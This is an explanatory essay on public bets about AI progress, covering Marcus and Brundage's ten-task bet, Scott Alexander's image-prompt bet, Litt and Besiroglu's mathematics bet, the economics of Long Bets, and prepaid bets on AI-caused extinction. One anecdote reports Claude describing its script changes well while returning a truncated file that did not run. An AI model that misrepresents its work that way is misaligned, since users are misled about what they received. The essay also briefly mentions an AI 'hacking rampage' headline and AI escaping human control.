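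The results so far look more like that future than like one in which all seven abilities arrive together. They do not show whether the danger is close, and the retrospective mostly records a misjudgment of how hard certain tests were.

### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published their bet on 30 December 2024, two months after Brundage left OpenAI. They took their ten tasks from lists Marcus had proposed earlier. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Judging by how Barnett and Besiroglu's list turned out, Marcus gave up the kind of task that is hardest for machines.

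Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Each man promised to donate his stake whatever the result, and the winner chooses where the loser's money goes.

No judge has ruled on any task. The second column therefore gives a provisional assessment.

| Task | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters | Unsettled; depends on how many errors count |
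| Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably within reach, though Marcus disputes it |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations, meaning invented facts | Unsettled; depends on accuracy more than style |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Unsettled; depends on the choice of games and on outside help |
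| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Unsettled; one clean brief would prove little |
| Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert | Unsettled; the terms include no test for "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Not shown |
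| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | Not shown |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Claimed only for mathematics, and perhaps not of that calibre |
| Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Shown in part |

Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are ones ordinary adults might be expected to do, two are expert work, and four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. They agree that completing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence that a machine has general intelligence.

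A panel chosen by mutual agreement will judge the bet, and it may consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges will consider whether AI can do each task at modest cost, which the bettors suggest should be about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The bettors don't want a task to fail merely because nobody saw a commercial reason to attempt it. Barnett and Besiroglu's dish-washing robot had to appear in public, whereas these judges could in principle pass a system that nobody has quite built. That is fairer to Brundage, but the judges must estimate what a small team could have achieved, and two reasonable panels might well disagree.

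Ten separate systems would not count. Some tailoring is acceptable, because people also study screenplays before they write a good one, but a system built from scratch for one task is not. Today's practice falls in between, since a developer can take one general model and give it different instructions, tools and memory for films, legal research and games. If the model is the same throughout, this looks more like tailoring than like ten systems, and the spending limits restrict how much tailoring is possible. The judges could still object if the surrounding software, rather than the model, performed most of each task.

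### The amendments and the problem of reliability

Marcus and Brundage later clarified two of the tasks. Biographies and obituaries have to match those in The New York Times in length and quality. This gives the judges something to compare the AI's writing with and rules out a correct but lifeless paragraph.

The change to the mathematical task was larger. Daniel Litt had raised concerns about its structure and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who originally framed the challenge. A proof in a recent paper usually relies on many earlier results, and a machine would also have to convert any that nobody had yet put into a computer-checkable form. Under the amended terms, the test covers only proofs whose theorems and definitions are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that would need at most N additional pages from other papers. Marcus and Brundage left N to be announced. The AI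 has to convert all 20 of the chosen papers, which must come from different areas.

The amendment makes each paper easier but requires all 20 to be correct. A system that converts 95% of papers correctly would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, if the results are independent. It would need to convert almost 97% correctly to have an even chance. OpenAI published many of its October 2026 mathematics manuscripts with machine-checked proofs, which is some evidence of the underlying skill, but those were proofs of its own results and not an independent selection from the literature.

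Most of the easier tasks have a similar requirement, such as that an answer be reliable or invent nothing, or that a program have no bugs. If a system makes an average of one programming error per 10,000 lines, scattered at random, a 10,000-line program would be free of errors only 37% of the time. For a 90% chance, the rate would have to fall to about one error in 95,000 lines, a standard few human programmers would meet. Marcus and Brundage do not say how many attempts the judges should look at. A reader who commented on the bet worried that the test could instead be too easy to pass, because a supporter of AI could pick out one lucky legal brief with no invented cases.

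The film task is also hard to judge because some films are ambiguous, and a panel could disagree about them just as viewers do. Another reader described a spirited discussion among several people who had seen a film more than five times and still couldn't say how sympathetic to the Nazis one character was meant to be. Replying under Marcus and Brundage, someone, apparently Marcus, said that the judges have broad discretion and that "hard to say", with considerations on each side, could be a great answer. Somebody else then insisted that in another film with a famously unclear killing, a detail about the killer's shoes settles the matter, and that an AI that missed it is certainly not AGI.

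The judges should probably apply the standard in the bettors' own description of the tasks. If a task is something to expect of an ordinary adult, they should allow the mistakes an ordinary adult makes, such as misremembering a plot. But the ban on inventing legal cases is explicit, and Marcus could fairly hold Brundage to it.

### Why seven successes are not enough

Three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize. If AI did only the other seven, Brundage would lose by one. He needs AI to do at least one of those three, and two if it fails at one of the other seven.

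If the other seven tasks were certain and each of the three had an independent 10% chance, Brundage would win 27% of the time. He would need each of the three to be 55% likely to reach his break-even probability of about 91%. If the threshold were seven, he could ignore prizes, and the bet would be about whether AI can do demanding but familiar work without mistakes.

One reader offered to join Marcus's side with a threshold of seven or even six tasks, which would have been a much bolder bet than Marcus's. Others complained that prize-winning work is too hard a test of general intelligence, since hardly any humans could do it. That is a fair objection to calling it a test of general intelligence, but the bettors were free to choose a hard test, and Brundage accepted this one.

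The book and screenplay tasks look difficult for Brundage. *hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of another list of predictions, provides some indirect evidence. One item required an original text adventure or visual novel, made from a one-paragraph request, that would rival particular games the author admired. According to two AI models the author consulted, nobody had clearly achieved this. An AI's assessment of AI is weak evidence, and games differ from novels, but sustaining quality over many hours is similarly difficult in both.

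The discovery task now looks more promising. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #189* that OpenAI released solutions in October 2026 to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of computing per question. That should be far below the bet's cost limit. However, there is no Nobel prize in mathematics, and solving a famous problem does not necessarily change how a field thinks. The judges would also have to consider how much people contributed. If they accepted even one result, Brundage would have the prize-level success he needs, but he would still need all seven remaining tasks, including the bug-free programs.

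### Marcus's count and Brundage's silence

Marcus thinks Brundage is nowhere near winning. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he looked back on 2025 and wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". On 2 September 2026, he put the number at approximately zero. He said that machines still make things up and that the best human writers produce work of Pulitzer quality, but he did not score each task. He wrote this about a month before OpenAI released its mathematical work.

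Zero seems too low for the novel-reading task, unless a single invented detail is enough to fail. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave AI a 99% chance of reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance of converting arbitrary mathematical proofs. But they gave Brundage only a 17% chance of winning the bet, which has a deadline two years earlier and also requires a prize-level success. Those forecasts are old, so they are better evidence of how the list is built than of Brundage's chances now.

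Some of Marcus's critics think AI can already do the tasks on his earlier lists. The livestream notes for Shapira (2026), *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, advertised a segment that would "demolish" predictions Marcus made in 2022, which included several of the same tasks. This boast doesn't measure what AI systems can do, but it suggests how differently Marcus and his critics judge the same systems.

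In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that even impressive performance on individual tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. This is compatible with the bet, in which Marcus called eight successes strong evidence but not proof, so he could lose, pay Brundage and still deny that AGI had arrived. The tasks also use films, novels and games that the system has not seen, which answers part of the complaint about familiar benchmarks.

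Brundage does not appear to have published a count of his own in 2026. Neither man seems to have named any judges, although according to the reply under the announcement, Marcus will not be one. They would be wise to choose judges soon, because each man can reject any candidate, and by the end of 2027 most people qualified to serve will have said in public what they think AI can do.

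## Relying on someone's judgement of quality: image prompts and mathematics papers

Marcus and Brundage's panel will have to decide whether a machine's book is of Pulitzer calibre, but that is only one of the bet's ten tasks. Two other bets depend entirely on a person judging whether a machine's work is good enough. Almost anyone can judge the first, which is about pictures, but very few people can judge the second, which is about research mathematics.

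### Five pictures

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to design a stained-glass window with OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2. It could draw most of the things he asked for but often combined them wrongly. When he wanted a woman with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half human and half raven. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. Alexander guessed that a few months of research would solve most of the problem. A reader called Vitor replied that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence, and offered to bet.

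Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the full terms. The bettors chose five scenes, each in a set style:

- stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth;
- oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat;
- digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail;
- 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick;
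- pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image generator available, and they would use it to make ten images for each of these prompts. He would win if at least three of the five prompts produced at least one image that was "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and Gwern Branwen would judge if they disagreed.

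Allowing ten attempts per prompt helped Alexander a great deal. If a generator gets a scene completely right 10% of the time, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If that held for all five prompts, Alexander would win the bet 77% of the time, compared with less than 1% if each prompt got a single image. Vitor noticed this soon after making the bet. In a comment under a post by Marcus (2022), he wrote that counting only the best image made the test too easy, but that he wouldn't pull out over it.

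### An early claim of victory

Alexander claimed victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. A Google employee had run the prompts through Imagen, an image generator not yet open to the public. Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander replaced all the people in the prompts with robots. He judged that Imagen had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts.

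Many readers disagreed, and Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI systems, offered to test the claim. Surge AI reported that ten of its raters marked the pictures and nine accepted the best cat picture. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. They split five to five on the best llama picture, and their reasons show how two careful people can mark the same image differently. The report gives the stake of the bet as $3,000, but the stake in the bettors' own terms is $100.

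| What the prompt required | A lenient judge | A strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| A child | A small robot is a fair substitute | The prompt asked for a child, and the robot looks like a teenager |
| Riding a llama through a desert | Correct | Correct |
| A bell on the llama's tail | There is a round object at the llama's rear | The object looks like a globe, and the robot may be holding it |

The words "correct in every particular" favour the strict judge, who needs only one fault to reject the picture. But they don't specify how closely the bell must resemble a real one. In this case the ambiguity made no difference, because Alexander would have had only two successes even if the llama picture had counted.

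Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) then asked whether Chen would judge that a generator had won by the end of 2023. Its 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%. Chen's team tested two newer generators in January 2024, and the better one, DALL-E 3, got only the cat and farmer prompts right. The forecasters had to predict Chen's standards as well as the technology, and they may have misjudged the standards more. Chen was hardly biased against AI. He had said in 2022 that he expected generators to get all five prompts right soon, and in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* he was still confident that Alexander would win by 2025.

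The next disagreement was over Google's Imagen 3, in December 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on LessWrong, gave it four out of five. Alexander, marking what was probably the same set of pictures, gave it three because he could not see any lipstick on the fox. Three would still have been enough to win, but he could not reach Chen to confirm the result, so he decided to wait for the deadline.

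### The result in 2025

On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alexander judged that it got all five right on the first attempt, and Branwen agreed that Alexander had clearly won the bet.

| Scene | Imagen, 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, 2022 (Chen) | DALL-E 3, 2024 (Chen) | Imagen 3, 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, 2025 (Alexander) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | No | No | No | No | Yes |
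| Cat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fox | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Farmer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Judging even the last column took some generosity. Readers complained that the basketball was orange, but Branwen called it red because he thought a yellow tint over the whole picture explained its colour. Readers also complained that nothing in the cat picture clearly showed a factory, that the fox lacked a proper snout, and that the dark lines in the stained glass did not join up as real leading would. A judge who accepted every complaint would have passed only the llama. But these readers did not deny that Alexander had won, and each complaint alone would have left him with four passing pictures.

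Vitor conceded, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, but he was unhappy with how Alexander had treated him. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that in 2022 he had woken up to find hundreds of people discussing the end of a bet that nobody had asked him about. He also denied ever agreeing to the robots, although Alexander had written that "we agreed" on them. By 2025 the generators could draw people, so this did not affect the result. Alexander accepted the criticism and apologized. (Vitor also said that he had received no apology in 2022, but the retraction reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen* includes the words "Sorry to Vitor and others".)

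### Whether the pictures settle the argument

Vitor does not think his loss settles the dispute about understanding. He wrote that he had been too pessimistic, though not by much, and that he would have won a two-year bet. The marks in the table support him on that. He now considers the prompts too easy and believes AI is still far from truly solving the problem. As evidence, he described asking Anthropic's Claude to add a small feature to a script. Claude explained its changes well but returned a file that was about half the length of the original and did not run.

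Alexander thinks that "real understanding" consists only of matching deeper patterns, and that better pattern-matching has overcome each supposed limit. He also reported a failure that supports the opposing view. When he asked GPT-4o for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key, it put the raven in the wrong place. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, grants that Alexander won on the specific terms but denies that AI has mastered compositionality.

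The result is good evidence against Vitor's forecast that this kind of failure would last. It is much weaker evidence that a generator can follow any description, however long, because each prompt contained only a few objects and one or two odd details. Vitor never claimed more for the bet than that. In 2022 he called it a way to state an intuition that could turn out false, and to make it harder to change one's position afterwards.

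### A paper as good as the best

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be writing first-rate mathematics papers by 2030. Besiroglu had changed sides since 2022, when he and Barnett bet on slow progress. He had also co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI.

Litt restated the terms in February 2026, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). His restated terms differ from the description in Besiroglu's (2025) prediction market, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*.

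| Term | Litt's account | Besiroglu's account |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Not specified | Number theory |
| Standard | The best few papers published in 2025 | Papers published in the *Annals* in 2025 |
| Independence | The AI works autonomously | The AI gets no detailed mathematical guidance |
| Cost | Comparable to that of human experts | Up to $100,000 of computing per paper |
| Deadline | By 2030 | March 2030 |
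| Judge | Litt | Litt |

The most important difference is the standard. The *Annals of Mathematics* is among the most selective journals in the field, but it publishes dozens of papers a year, so most of them are not among the year's best few. An AI paper could therefore be good enough for the *Annals* and still fail the test as Litt describes it.

The cost limit is also unclear. Suppose an AI system spends $1,000 on each manuscript and one in 200 is excellent. Each excellent paper then costs $1,000 if failures don't count toward the limit and $200,000 if they do. If a mathematician has to read all 200 to find the excellent one, the system has arguably not produced the paper autonomously.

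Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, so he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* (2026) reported that he had given AI a 25% chance, but the odds imply only that he thought its chance was at most 25%. In his 2026 statement he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." He has not conceded, and the terms don't require him to before the deadline. Traders on Besiroglu's market gave AI a 56% chance in December 2025 and 63% in April 2026.

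### What the 2026 results leave for Litt to judge

Some of the evidence available in early 2026 came from a test called First Proof. A group of mathematicians chose ten lemmas from their unreleased work and gave AI companies a week to prove them. Lemmas are smaller results that a paper proves on the way to its main theorem. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, OpenAI's model appeared to prove five and Google DeepMind's six, although experts disagreed about one of the six. Litt said that the systems had done better than he expected. But mathematicians had chosen the questions, knowing that the answers mattered to a larger argument, whereas the author of a leading paper has to find a question worth asking.

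By 2030, Litt may have to judge much more AI work. Suppose a company publishes several hundred manuscripts by one of its models, only some of which have computer-checked proofs in Lean.

If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a judge can be almost certain that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the text, since a slightly wrong definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. Without a formal proof, specialists have to check the argument itself, which can take months for a difficult paper, and until they do, the result is a claim by the company that made the model.

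A computer cannot settle Litt's bet either. Lean will accept a correct proof of a new theorem even if no mathematician cares about the result, so Litt will have to compare the model's papers with the best work of 2025 for depth, originality and usefulness. A large batch of manuscripts would still improve Besiroglu's chances, because only a small share would need to be excellent. How much it helped him would depend on how independently the model had worked and how heavily Litt counted the weaker papers against the batch.

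### Limiting a judge's discretion

Fixed examples, like the five prompts, leave a judge the least room for discretion. Neither side can hunt for an easy case afterwards, and onlookers can compare the marks. But the prompts were public for three years, so a developer could have trained a generator on them. Marcus raised this objection, and Alexander answered that GPT-4o did just as well on other prompts of similar difficulty. A better safeguard, suggested by a reader, was to have Branwen write some new prompts at the end. Litt and Besiroglu can't choose the problems in advance, because the AI has to produce something new, but they could set the standard in advance by naming the 2025 papers that Litt will use for comparison.

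Judges also tend to see what they expect. Chen's company tested this by showing raters the Imagen pictures without the prompts and asking them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned a factory or noticed that the robot was looking at the cat, yet nine out of ten accepted a picture of that scene once they had read the prompt. Chen admitted that, until the raters pointed it out, he had not noticed that the fox was standing on the astronaut's hand. Asking raters to guess the prompt would be too harsh a test for settling a bet, since people leave out many things that they can see.

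In another test, 20 raters compared pictures by Imagen and DALL-E 2 without knowing which was which. They slightly preferred DALL-E 2 on the farmer prompt, where Alexander had passed Imagen and failed DALL-E 2. Hiding the source removes one kind of bias, but comparing two machines only shows which is better. To learn whether a machine is good enough, the judge also needs to see human work. Litt could read AI manuscripts alongside new human papers with the names removed. This would be hard to arrange because specialists often know who is working on what, and many would recognize a major result from a talk or an early draft.

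Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's mistakes. If each judge has a 20% chance of marking a picture wrongly, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. An even number of judges can tie, as Chen's ten raters did over the llama. Extra judges help much less when the judges share a bias, such as a taste for a particular kind of mathematics.

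The bettors also have to say whether the judges vote on each scene or on the overall result. Suppose three judges all pass the cat and the farmer. One also passes the raven, another the llama and the third the fox. Each judge has passed three of the five scenes, so all three think Alexander has won. But if they vote on each scene separately, only the cat and the farmer get a majority, and he loses with two.

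### Trusting a bettor to judge

Litt will decide a bet in which he has money at stake, as Caplan will when he grades his own exams. Besiroglu had good reasons to accept him as judge. Few people can judge a leading paper in number theory, and Litt's reputation among mathematicians probably matters more to him than the stake. He is also known as an AI sceptic, so if he says that a machine has matched the best human work, hardly anyone will suspect him of being generous. A ruling in his own favour would be less convincing, but he has already said, four years early, that he expects to lose, which suggests that he isn't looking for excuses.

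Even an honest judge may be inconsistent. Nothing suggests that Alexander meant to deceive anyone in 2022, but he marked the same prompt by two standards in a single post. He failed DALL-E 2 because its farmer stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it, then passed Imagen's robot as "sort of an attempt" at a farmer, partly because it had a little hat. He later said he had let his excitement get ahead of the fact that he had a bet with a real person.

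Litt could make the opposite mistake without noticing. By 2030, mathematicians may be so used to good AI papers that a result which would have astonished them in 2025 looks routine. The terms tie the standard to 2025 to prevent this, but that works only if Litt can remember how impressive that year's papers seemed when they were new. He could write down his assessment of several of them now. He and Besiroglu should also agree on a substitute judge, since Alexander found in 2024 that a judge can become impossible to reach.

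## Setting the odds, the stakes and the time of payment

Even with a clear test and an honest judge, a bet can be a bad deal for the winner if payment takes too long. Kapor and Kurzweil's deadline comes 27 years after they made their bet. In that time, the money could earn more elsewhere, inflation could reduce its value, and the loser could die or refuse to pay. People who expect AI to kill everyone have another problem, since nobody could pay them if they were right.

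### Locking up the stakes

The blogger Jeff Kaufman compares three ways of handling the money in *Long Term Bets* (2019). With people he trusts, he confirms the terms by email and nobody sets anything aside. If he trusts them less or the sum is larger, both sides can pay into an investment account that goes to the winner. When trust is very low, he recommends Long Bets, but it is expensive. He calculates that the Long Now Foundation ends up with 41% of the fund on a 30-year bet with a real return of 4% and inflation of 2%.

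In *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), Kaufman works out how sure someone has to be before a Long Bet sends more money to their charity than simply investing the stake and donating it later. Suppose each side puts in $1,000 and investments grow by a factor *g* before the deadline. The $2,000 fund earns 2,000 × (*g* − 1) and keeps half of that, so the winner's charity gets 1,000 × (1 + *g*). Without the bet, the charity would get 1,000 × *g*. If *p* is the chance of winning, the bet is better only when

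*p* > *g* / (1 + *g*)

At a 7% annual return, a bettor needs a 60% chance of winning to justify a six-year bet, 75% for 16 years and 90% for 32 years. Kapor and Kurzweil's 27-year bet required 86%. They could not both have had that chance of winning, so at least one of them could have expected to do more for his charity by not betting.

The calculation treats money that goes to the opponent's charity, or to the foundation, as wasted. The programmer who wrote the original Long Bets software objected to this in the comments on Kaufman's post. Speaking unofficially, he said that nobody makes a Long Bet to increase a donation. He said that people want a public test of two opposing views, and that many probably like the idea of supporting the foundation.

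### Branwen's evaluation of Long Bets

Gwern Branwen had already tried to use the site to increase his own giving. In 2017 (*Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*), he went through its roughly 207 outstanding predictions and excluded those that had expired or that nobody could judge. He estimated the probability of each remaining prediction, then compared the expected payout from betting against it with the return on a stock index fund. The probabilities were his opinion, though he was an experienced forecaster with more than 2,000 judged predictions on another site.

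Branwen assumed that the foundation's conservative fund would grow by 3% a year and an index fund by 7%. A bet lasting *t* years is then worthwhile only if 2*p* × 1.03^*t* is greater than 1.07^*t*, where *p* is the bettor's chance of winning. The bettor needs a 54% chance of winning for a two-year bet and 73% for a ten-year bet. Beyond about 18 years, even a bettor who was certain to win would do better with the index fund. Kaufman's figures are more favourable to Long Bets because he assumed that its fund would earn the full 7% before the foundation took its half.

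About 41 predictions looked profitable to bet against, but the profit was mostly theoretical. Branwen set aside $1,200 and challenged four predictors, but only one showed any interest. Predictors can turn down a challenge at no cost beyond the publication fee.

In 15 years the site had registered only 29 bets, nine of which had finished. Outstanding stakes totalled $1,041,800, of which $1 million was a single bet by the investor Warren Buffett that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds. The foundation did not hold Buffett's money. Each side had paid $318,250 for a government bond that would be worth $500,000 after ten years, and they later exchanged the bonds for shares in Buffett's company.

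Branwen also found that, among expired predictions, false ones outnumbered true ones by more than three to one. Since the site allows only even odds, he concluded that the predictors were badly overconfident.

He suggested that the foundation allow uneven odds, invest in a global stock index, reject vague predictions and perhaps collect the minimum stake in advance. He thought it should otherwise close the site. The foundation said it would keep his list of bad predictions in mind if it ever updated the site, and that it planned to review its fund's performance publicly at the end of 2017. It does not seem to have answered his wider criticism. The Long Now Foundation still listed Long Bets among its projects in June 2025, and a copy of its rules saved in April 2026 has the same odds, minimum stake and fees.

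Branwen makes a strong case that Long Bets is a poor way to raise money. His claim that it has not changed any conversations is less convincing for AI. Kapor and Kurzweil's bet, though an exception like Buffett's, has led to a Metaculus question and several prediction markets.

### Default, inflation and death

The bettors on explosive growth trusted each other to pay, which avoided the cost of locking up money. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets up three separate two-person bets. If they lost, Moll would owe MacAskill $40,000, and Andrew Ho would owe Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen $100,000 each. If Ho could not pay, Albanie and Cohen would get nothing.

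A risk of default raises the winning chance that a bettor needs. If someone risks *a* to win *b*, and expects to collect only a fraction *r* of any winnings on average, the break-even probability becomes

*a* / (*a* + *r* × *b*)

For the believers in fast growth, it rises from 20% to about 24% if they expect to collect 80% of what they win.

The formula also covers a common problem in bets on AI. If output per person jumps by 15% in a year, the winners may be so much richer that an extra dollar matters less to them. If it matters half as much as it does now, *r* is 0.5 and the break-even probability is 33%, even though everyone pays in full. MacAskill may have less of this problem than the others, because Moll would send MacAskill's winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or other extreme risks, and such a charity might need the money more in a year of explosive growth.

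At 3% annual inflation, a fixed $500 loses about 16% of its value in six years, but bettors can tie the amount to a price index, as the growth bettors did. They can also plan for a bettor's death. Long Bets lets the foundation choose a replacement charity if the winner is dead and the original charity no longer exists. In a private bet, the bettors have to specify whether their heirs inherit the debt.

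Small stakes reduce most of these dangers, but they give bettors less reason to be careful. At even odds, someone with a 60% chance of winning and $100 at risk expects to gain $20, which hardly justifies spending an evening on the wording. In a bet of that size, reputation probably matters more than the money. Large stakes get more attention, but they give the loser more reason to default and increase what the winner loses if that happens.

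### Paying the pessimist first

None of this helps someone who expects to be dead when the bet ends. The solution is for the optimist to pay at the start, so that the pessimist can spend the money while there is still time. If the world survives, the pessimist pays back more. This is the reverse of Barnett's bet with Caplan, where the man who believed in AI paid first.

Econlib (2012) published an early version of the idea, for people who expected US government bonds to be worthless within a dozen years. It advised them to find someone who disagreed and take $1 now in return for $2 after 12 years, or perhaps $4 if they could not offer any collateral. The extra $2 compensates the lender for the risk of default, since a 50% chance of $4 is worth as much on average as a certain $2.

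Caplan used prepayment in his 2017 bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky and again in a 2026 bet with Greg Colbourn, an investor who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Between those two bets, Colbourn made a much larger one with Vasco Grilo, a donor who no longer believed in spending money to prevent human extinction.

| | Caplan and Yudkowsky | Grilo and Colbourn | Caplan and Colbourn |
|---|---|---|---|
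| Paid at the start | $100 in January 2017 | €10,000 in spring 2024 | $250 in early 2026 |
| Owed if the world survives | $200, adjusted for inflation | €20,000, adjusted for inflation | $500, adjusted for inflation |
| Date that decides the bet | 1 January 2030 | End of 2027 | 1 January 2030 |
| Time until repayment | 13 years | 3.7 years | Just under 4 years |
| Real annual return for the optimist | 5.5% | 21% | About 20% |

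In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan describes the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his money by investing it elsewhere. Yudkowsky keeps the $100 only if AI outside human control has ended the world and no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface. If someone deliberately used an AI under their control to kill everybody, Caplan would officially win but could not collect. Yudkowsky's heirs owe the money if they inherit more than $200 from him.

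Yudkowsky also bet because Caplan had never lost a public bet. He made Caplan announce that the bet was an attempt to exploit this record to keep the world from being destroyed.

Grilo gives his terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). He sent the €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organization of his choice, in January 2028. Grilo would probably choose an animal welfare charity, so the bet works like an exchange of donations, with AI safety receiving its donation first. The debt is in euros but is adjusted for US consumer prices, so exchange-rate changes could make the repayment worth somewhat more or less than double the original sum in real terms.

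In all three bets, the pessimist could be largely right and still have to pay. A disaster that killed almost everyone would not cancel Yudkowsky's debt, or Colbourn's debt to Grilo if one of his heirs survived. Colbourn got an easier condition in 2025 from another donor, who gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. Under that bet, Colbourn owes nothing on a payment date if the human population has fallen to a billion or less.

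### How likely doom has to be

Suppose that a pessimist receives 1 unit of money today and has to repay 2 units, after inflation, in *t* years if humanity survives. Let *d* be the chance that it does not. Suppose also that, apart from the risk of doom, the pessimist discounts future money at a real 5% a year. The expected cost of repayment, in today's terms, is

2 × (1 − *d*) / 1.05^*t*

The pessimist gains on average if this is less than 1, which means

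*d* > 1 − 1.05^*t* / 2

For Grilo's 3.7 years, the chance of doom must exceed about 40%. For Yudkowsky's 13 years, about 6% is enough. (In his 2026 post, Caplan gives the length of the first bet as 12 years, which would make the threshold 10%, but January 2017 to January 2030 is 13.)

Caplan says that Colbourn accepted the same terms as Yudkowsky, but Colbourn has to repay double in under four years, which is far more expensive. At the annual return in the 2017 bet, he would owe about $305 on his $250 instead of $500. Caplan argues that people who fear AI should still find the new bet attractive, because AI has advanced faster than most of them expected. That holds only if they put the chance of doom by 2030 at about 40% or more, and many people who are seriously worried about AI would put it lower.

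In the discussion of his bet with Grilo, Colbourn put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%. His expected repayment is therefore €10,000, the amount Grilo gave, so in effect he has borrowed at a real interest rate of zero.

The formula assumes that the pessimist cares only about average returns and can spend the money before the world ends. As one commenter pointed out, someone who would have died with €20,000 unspent gains nothing from receiving another €10,000. The formula also depends heavily on the 5%. Colbourn expected his investments in start-ups and cryptocurrency to more than double if the world survived, and he thought money for PauseAI would do far more good in 2024 than twice as much in 2028. Someone who discounts the future at 21% a year would break even on Grilo's terms even with no chance of doom.

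Grilo, by contrast, puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, so he worries only about whether Colbourn will pay. At a 5% real return, his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 by January 2028, so he needs to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 on average, and he expected to receive 90%.

### Borrowing from a bank instead

Human extinction would also cancel a bank loan. If Colbourn could borrow €10,000 at a real interest rate of 5%, he would owe the bank about €12,000 in January 2028, compared with €20,000 to Grilo. The loan is therefore cheaper however likely extinction is. Zach Stein-Perlman made this objection under Grilo's post, saying that Colbourn had made a bad bet given his own beliefs.

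Caplan says that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who said that a man with such views avoided the question when Bloom asked whether he was still saving for retirement and his children's education.

Limited credit partly explains Colbourn's choice. He said that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that he could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. He feared that the rate might go above 15%. But even at 15%, he would owe only about €16,700 after 3.7 years, less than he owes Grilo, so interest rates alone do not explain his choice. He said his main reason was to show publicly that he was serious.

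People with investments can borrow more easily. Stein-Perlman suggested that someone with €20,000 in shares could sell them, spend €10,000, and add €10,000 of borrowed money to the rest to buy €20,000 of shares again. Colbourn replied that a 50% fall in the market would then wipe out the investor's own money. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 60% still has, by their own estimate, a 40% chance of living with the debt.

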